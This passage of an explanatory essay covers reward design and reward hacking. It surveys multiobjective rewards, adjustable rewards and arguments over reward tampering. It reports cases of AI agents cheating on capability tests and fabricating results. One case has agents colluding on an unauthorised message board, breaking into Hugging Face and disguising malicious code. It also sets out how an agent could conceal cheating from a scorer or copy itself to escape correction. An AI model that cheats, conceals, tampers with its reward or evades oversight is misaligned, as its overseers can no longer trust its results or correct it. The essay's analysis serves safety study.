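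A single number that is not a weighted sum can still express the manager's limit. At the end of each week, she could give a reward equal to the number of parcels if there were at most two near misses, and 0 otherwise. Medium would then score 650, slow 400 and fast 0. Sutton seems to regard all such problems as scalar ones. According to Vamplew and colleagues, he told them after a talk in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". They reply that the weekly reward has practical drawbacks, because the robots would learn slowly from one reward a week and would have to keep count of near misses. If the robots have to track each objective anyway, they might as well learn from each one directly.

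Vamplew and colleagues would therefore give the agent a separate reward for each objective and a rule for trading them off. Such an agent could switch to the slow speed as soon as the manager stopped tolerating near misses. This could matter for safety, because laws and public attitudes can change quickly. An agent that estimates each objective separately can also explain its choices. It might report that it turned left because that halved the risk of hitting someone, though it took a few seconds longer.

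Separate objectives also help an agent detect a trade-off it has never faced. In one of Vamplew and colleagues' examples, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. The system could detect its uncertainty and request instructions from a person, or shut down safely if nobody answers. If the parrot flies straight into the machinery, the system has to act immediately, but people can review the decision afterwards and change the trade-off.

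These are good reasons to keep performance and safety separate, although doing so takes more computing and few researchers have worked on it. Someone must still decide how much safety to give up for performance when choosing the rule that combines the objectives. Separate rewards also don't protect against harms nobody thought to list. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that a superintelligent agent might deceive the people who review it, however many rewards it has. A single number is strictly insufficient only for goals such as giving one objective absolute priority over another.

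### Letting users adjust the reward

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, keep a scalar reward but let users change how it is calculated. They want rewards to come from the consequences of an action rather than from an expert's opinion of it beforehand. For example, a cake would be rated by someone who has eaten it rather than by an expert who has only read the recipe. Exam results, heart rates and carbon dioxide levels also measure consequences. They accept that people could not direct an agent as they liked if it maximised just one of these measurements.

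They suggest using a neural network to calculate the reward from many such measurements, combined according to what the user wants. For a user who asks to get fitter, it might combine her heart rate, hours of sleep and number of steps. She also reports how satisfied she is, and a slower learning process adjusts the network to increase her satisfaction. Suppose the reward starts out as steps alone, and the agent pushes her to walk 30,000 a day. When her knees hurt and she complains, the slower process adjusts the network to give less weight to steps and more to rest.

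In the same way, Silver and Sutton expect people's signs of concern to change a paperclip-making AI's reward before the AI uses up the Earth's resources. They compare this to people who set each other targets and revise them when somebody games them. They admit there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and they also acknowledge that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods.

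Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of reinforcement learning agents, argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that the plan would fail. He points out that an agent could raise a step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker, or by forcing her to exercise. If the reward depends on her satisfaction, the agent could pressure her into saying she is satisfied. Byrnes imagines the adjustable reward as a formula with 100 weights, one for each measurement. If every choice of weights would lead a very capable agent to do something dangerous, a better way of choosing them wouldn't help.

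Byrnes also doubts that corrections would always come in time. Engineers now train an agent, watch what it does and, if it misbehaves, switch it off and change the reward. He expects this to work well until agents can plan for it, after which a capable agent with the wrong goal would treat the engineers as an obstacle. If such an agent copied itself to another computer, a low reward afterwards would come too late to correct it. Rewarding only short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour, might make elaborate schemes less attractive, but it would also remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

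Byrnes challenges Silver and Sutton to write down a specific reward so that he can show how an agent would game it. The request is fair because their proposal contains no formula, but he does not prove that every choice of weights is dangerous, and he admits that he has no working alternative either. For a fitness app that can do little more than send messages, adjusting the reward after complaints is sensible and would probably be enough. The proposal is much less convincing for the agents that Silver and Sutton hope to build, which would be able to influence the complaints or prevent the adjustment.

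Byrnes was less worried about the language models of the time, because they had learned much of their behaviour from human text. When a reader asked about the dishonesty of o3, an OpenAI model, he replied that it was probably a minor training problem that companies would correct in the very near future, but they had not corrected it by the middle of 2026.

### Reward hacking in recent models

Designers can seldom measure exactly what they want, so they reward a proxy that is easier to measure and usually correlates with it. Suppose a robot's owner wants both her living room and her bedroom clean, but the robot's sensor covers only the living room. At first, 50% of the living room and 40% of the bedroom are clean. The robot then neglects the bedroom, and the living room reaches 60% while the bedroom drops to 10%. The robot's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.6, but the total the owner cares about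 falls from 0.9 to 0.7.

*Defining and characterizing reward gaming* (2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected return of the true reward. It proves that if an agent can choose any policy, including random ones, this holds only when the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. An agent can therefore game almost any proxy in principle. Only experiments can show how often it will, because that depends on its abilities and training.

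METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran into the problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. From the results, METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) says a model cheats when it raises its result by exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

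| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

The estimate changes by a factor of more than 20 depending on how the testers treat cheating, and METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Cheating therefore makes it harder to find out what a model can do, which people need to know before deciding how closely to supervise it. METR cautions that the wording of prompts and tasks also affects how often a model cheats. Its report does not establish that rewards in training caused the behaviour, although a model that had earned rewards by cheating in training would be likely to cheat in a test too. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication,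 but METR says this did not change its conclusions. According to R&D World, OpenAI also admits in its own documentation to "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

METR takes some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It would worry more if a later model suddenly seemed honest, since that model might only have learned to avoid detection. For the same reason, METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train models on their private reasoning. If bad intentions in the reasoning lowered the reward, a model could raise its reward by hiding them.

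A more serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat. Within about four hours, they had a cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days trying to make its results look legitimate, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

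The investigators read the agents' reasoning to learn why they had joined. Most often, the agents had joined to find out how the test's scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. They wrongly believed the scorer would fail anyone who had obviously cheated. Deceiving people rarely seemed to be their goal. Most of the activity came from an unreleased OpenAI model, and roughly 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

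According to the LessWrong discussion of the investigation, the full report estimates that 30 to 40% of the target programs were impossible to break into in the intended way, which left an honest agent no way to succeed on those tasks. Suppose a developer trains an agent on an impossible task, with a reward of 1 for an apparent success, 0 for an honest failure and −1 for cheating that the scorer detects. If the scorer detects 20% of cheating, an agent that cheats receives 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, more than it would for an honest failure. Raising the penalty to 9 lowers that average to 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, which is worse than an honest failure. But if the agent learns to hide its cheating so that the scorer detects only 5%, its average rises to 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5. Hiding therefore adds 1.5 to the average reward under the large penalty, but only 0.3 under the small one, where the average rises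 from 0.6 to 0.9. A harsher penalty can discourage most agents from cheating while giving skilled ones a stronger reason to conceal it.

Removing impossible tasks, or rewarding an agent for correctly reporting that a task is impossible, would fix some of this but not all of it, since agents also cheated in METR's own test. The investigation covered only one week of activity, the investigators could not run the main model themselves, and they relied heavily on OpenAI's models to read the transcripts. It is good evidence of what the agents did and wrote, but weaker evidence of how training made them behave that way.

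### Whether agents come to want reward

If an agent trained to maximise reward comes to want the reward itself, it has a reason to seize control of whatever produces that reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that the way training works does not imply that an agent will come to want reward. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. For example, an agent trained to find and eat pizza would be a reward optimizer if it reliably chose a button that gave reward over a pizza that gave none.

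Turner argues that in policy gradient training, reward only scales the updates, and the network never has to observe or represent it. An agent rewarded for eating pizza may just learn to head for pizza, and keep doing so after its developers stop giving rewards. If during training it never pressed the button that delivers reward, no update made pressing it more likely.

People are a rough example. Byrnes notes that many avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though taking it would trigger the brain's reward system. They act on what they have learned to value rather than on the reward they would receive. But Byrnes does not find this reassuring, because some people with an addiction take a medicine that makes the drug less rewarding, which amounts to editing their own reward. An artificial agent that did the same would escape the control its designers meant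 to have through the reward.

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne reached a very different conclusion in 2022, but about a different kind of agent, one that learns what causes its reward and plans accordingly. They argue that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would tamper with its reward and stop people from interfering. Suppose a screen displays a score for the state of the world, and a camera reads the score and passes it to the agent as a reward. Everything the agent has experienced fits two explanations: it is rewarded for the number on the screen, or for the number the camera reads. It can find out which is right by holding a different number in front of the camera. If this raises the reward, the agent has reason to keep doing it and to prevent people from stopping it.

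The two arguments are compatible, because only the second requires an agent that predicts reward and chooses actions to obtain it. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting his essay to policy-gradient methods that have no model of the environment, such as PPO. *When is reward ever the optimization target* asks how much this leaves out and cites the writer gwern, who thinks that many other reinforcement learning algorithms do aim at reward. AlphaZero, for example, chooses moves by searching for positions that it predicts will lead to a win. It can't tamper with the result, but only because every action available to it is a legal move on the board.

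It also matters whether learning ever stops. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes agents whose training ends before people use them from agents that continue to learn. Reward stops affecting the first kind once training ends, but continues to shape the second kind as they act. Silver and Sutton want agents of the second kind, with world models that predict future rewards. Turner's argument therefore gives little reassurance about their plan, even if it is right about most of today's training.

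The Hugging Face incident is mixed evidence in this dispute. Hundreds of agents focused heavily on how a scorer worked and tried to score well without doing the task as intended, which resembles the behaviour Cohen and his co-authors predicted. However, Greenblatt reports that some agents ended their own runs to gather information about the scorer for the others. An agent pursuing only its own reward would not give it up for the group. One agent, quoted in the LessWrong discussion, identified the attack as malicious and refused to take part.

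The agents' reasoning is also compatible with a simpler aim, to pass whatever test they are given. An agent could learn this aim from policy-gradient training because passing tests earned reward, just as another agent learns to head for pizza. It might never think about reward. To tell the two aims apart, researchers would have to offer a choice like the one in Turner's definition, between a correct solution that goes unrecorded and a recorded pass without a solution. The distinction makes little difference to the safety of the company whose computers the agents broke into.

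### Whether words are harder to game

Feedback in words might seem safer because a reader can object to a trick that nobody anticipated. A fitness tracker strapped to a paint shaker will count the shaking as steps, but a person who saw it would not praise it as exercise. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes expects reward hacking to be a serious problem for future reinforcement learning agents, partly because programmers write their rewards in code rather than in natural language. Code applies a rule exactly as written, while a competent reader can also consider its purpose.

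Luo and colleagues' claim that training on comments avoids reward hacking fits poorly with their own experiment, in which praise for concise answers made the model's answers ever shorter. Their mathematics shows why words offer no special protection: the ideal policy weights answers by their chance of praise, whatever the reason for the praise. Suppose half the model's answers are sound and half are confident but flawed, and the reviewer praises 60% of the sound answers and 80% of the flawed ones. After one round, the share of flawed answers rises from 50% to 0.4 / 0.7, or about 57%. If each round builds on the last, the share reaches about 95% after ten. The reviewer's mistakes are enough to cause this increase, even if the model has no intent to deceive.

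Models can also game feedback without any change to their weights. Jane Pan and colleagues showed this in 2024 with a language model that repeatedly revised essays using written comments and ratings from a second model. The second model's ratings rose more than those of human readers. The risk is greatest when the same underlying model both writes and evaluates, as in Self-Refine, because the writer and evaluator then share the same weaknesses.

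The Hugging Face investigation includes an example of a misleading written evaluation. One agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description. According to the full report, as quoted in the LessWrong discussion, the AI system that analysed the transcript did not make clear that the submission was malicious and deceptive. A second AI analyst thought the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the submission. The investigators found no specific evidence that either analyst deliberately understated the problem. But training the agent on these analyses would have taught it that such behaviour was nearly acceptable.

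Tricks can also spread faster through words than through scores. An agent that sees only passes and failures has to discover a cheat for itself, whereas an agent that reads a description of one can use it immediately, because the description, like a good critique, explains what to do next. The agents on the message board learned from each other in this way.

Written feedback makes some mistakes easier to find. If a reviewer gives a flawed answer 9 out of 10, a developer sees only the 9. If the reviewer also writes that the answer is convincing because it sounds confident, the developer can see what went wrong and change the reviewer's instructions. This works only if the comments reflect the reviewer's actual reasons and someone reads them. With millions of training attempts, people can read only a small sample, and they may have to rely on other models to choose that sample.
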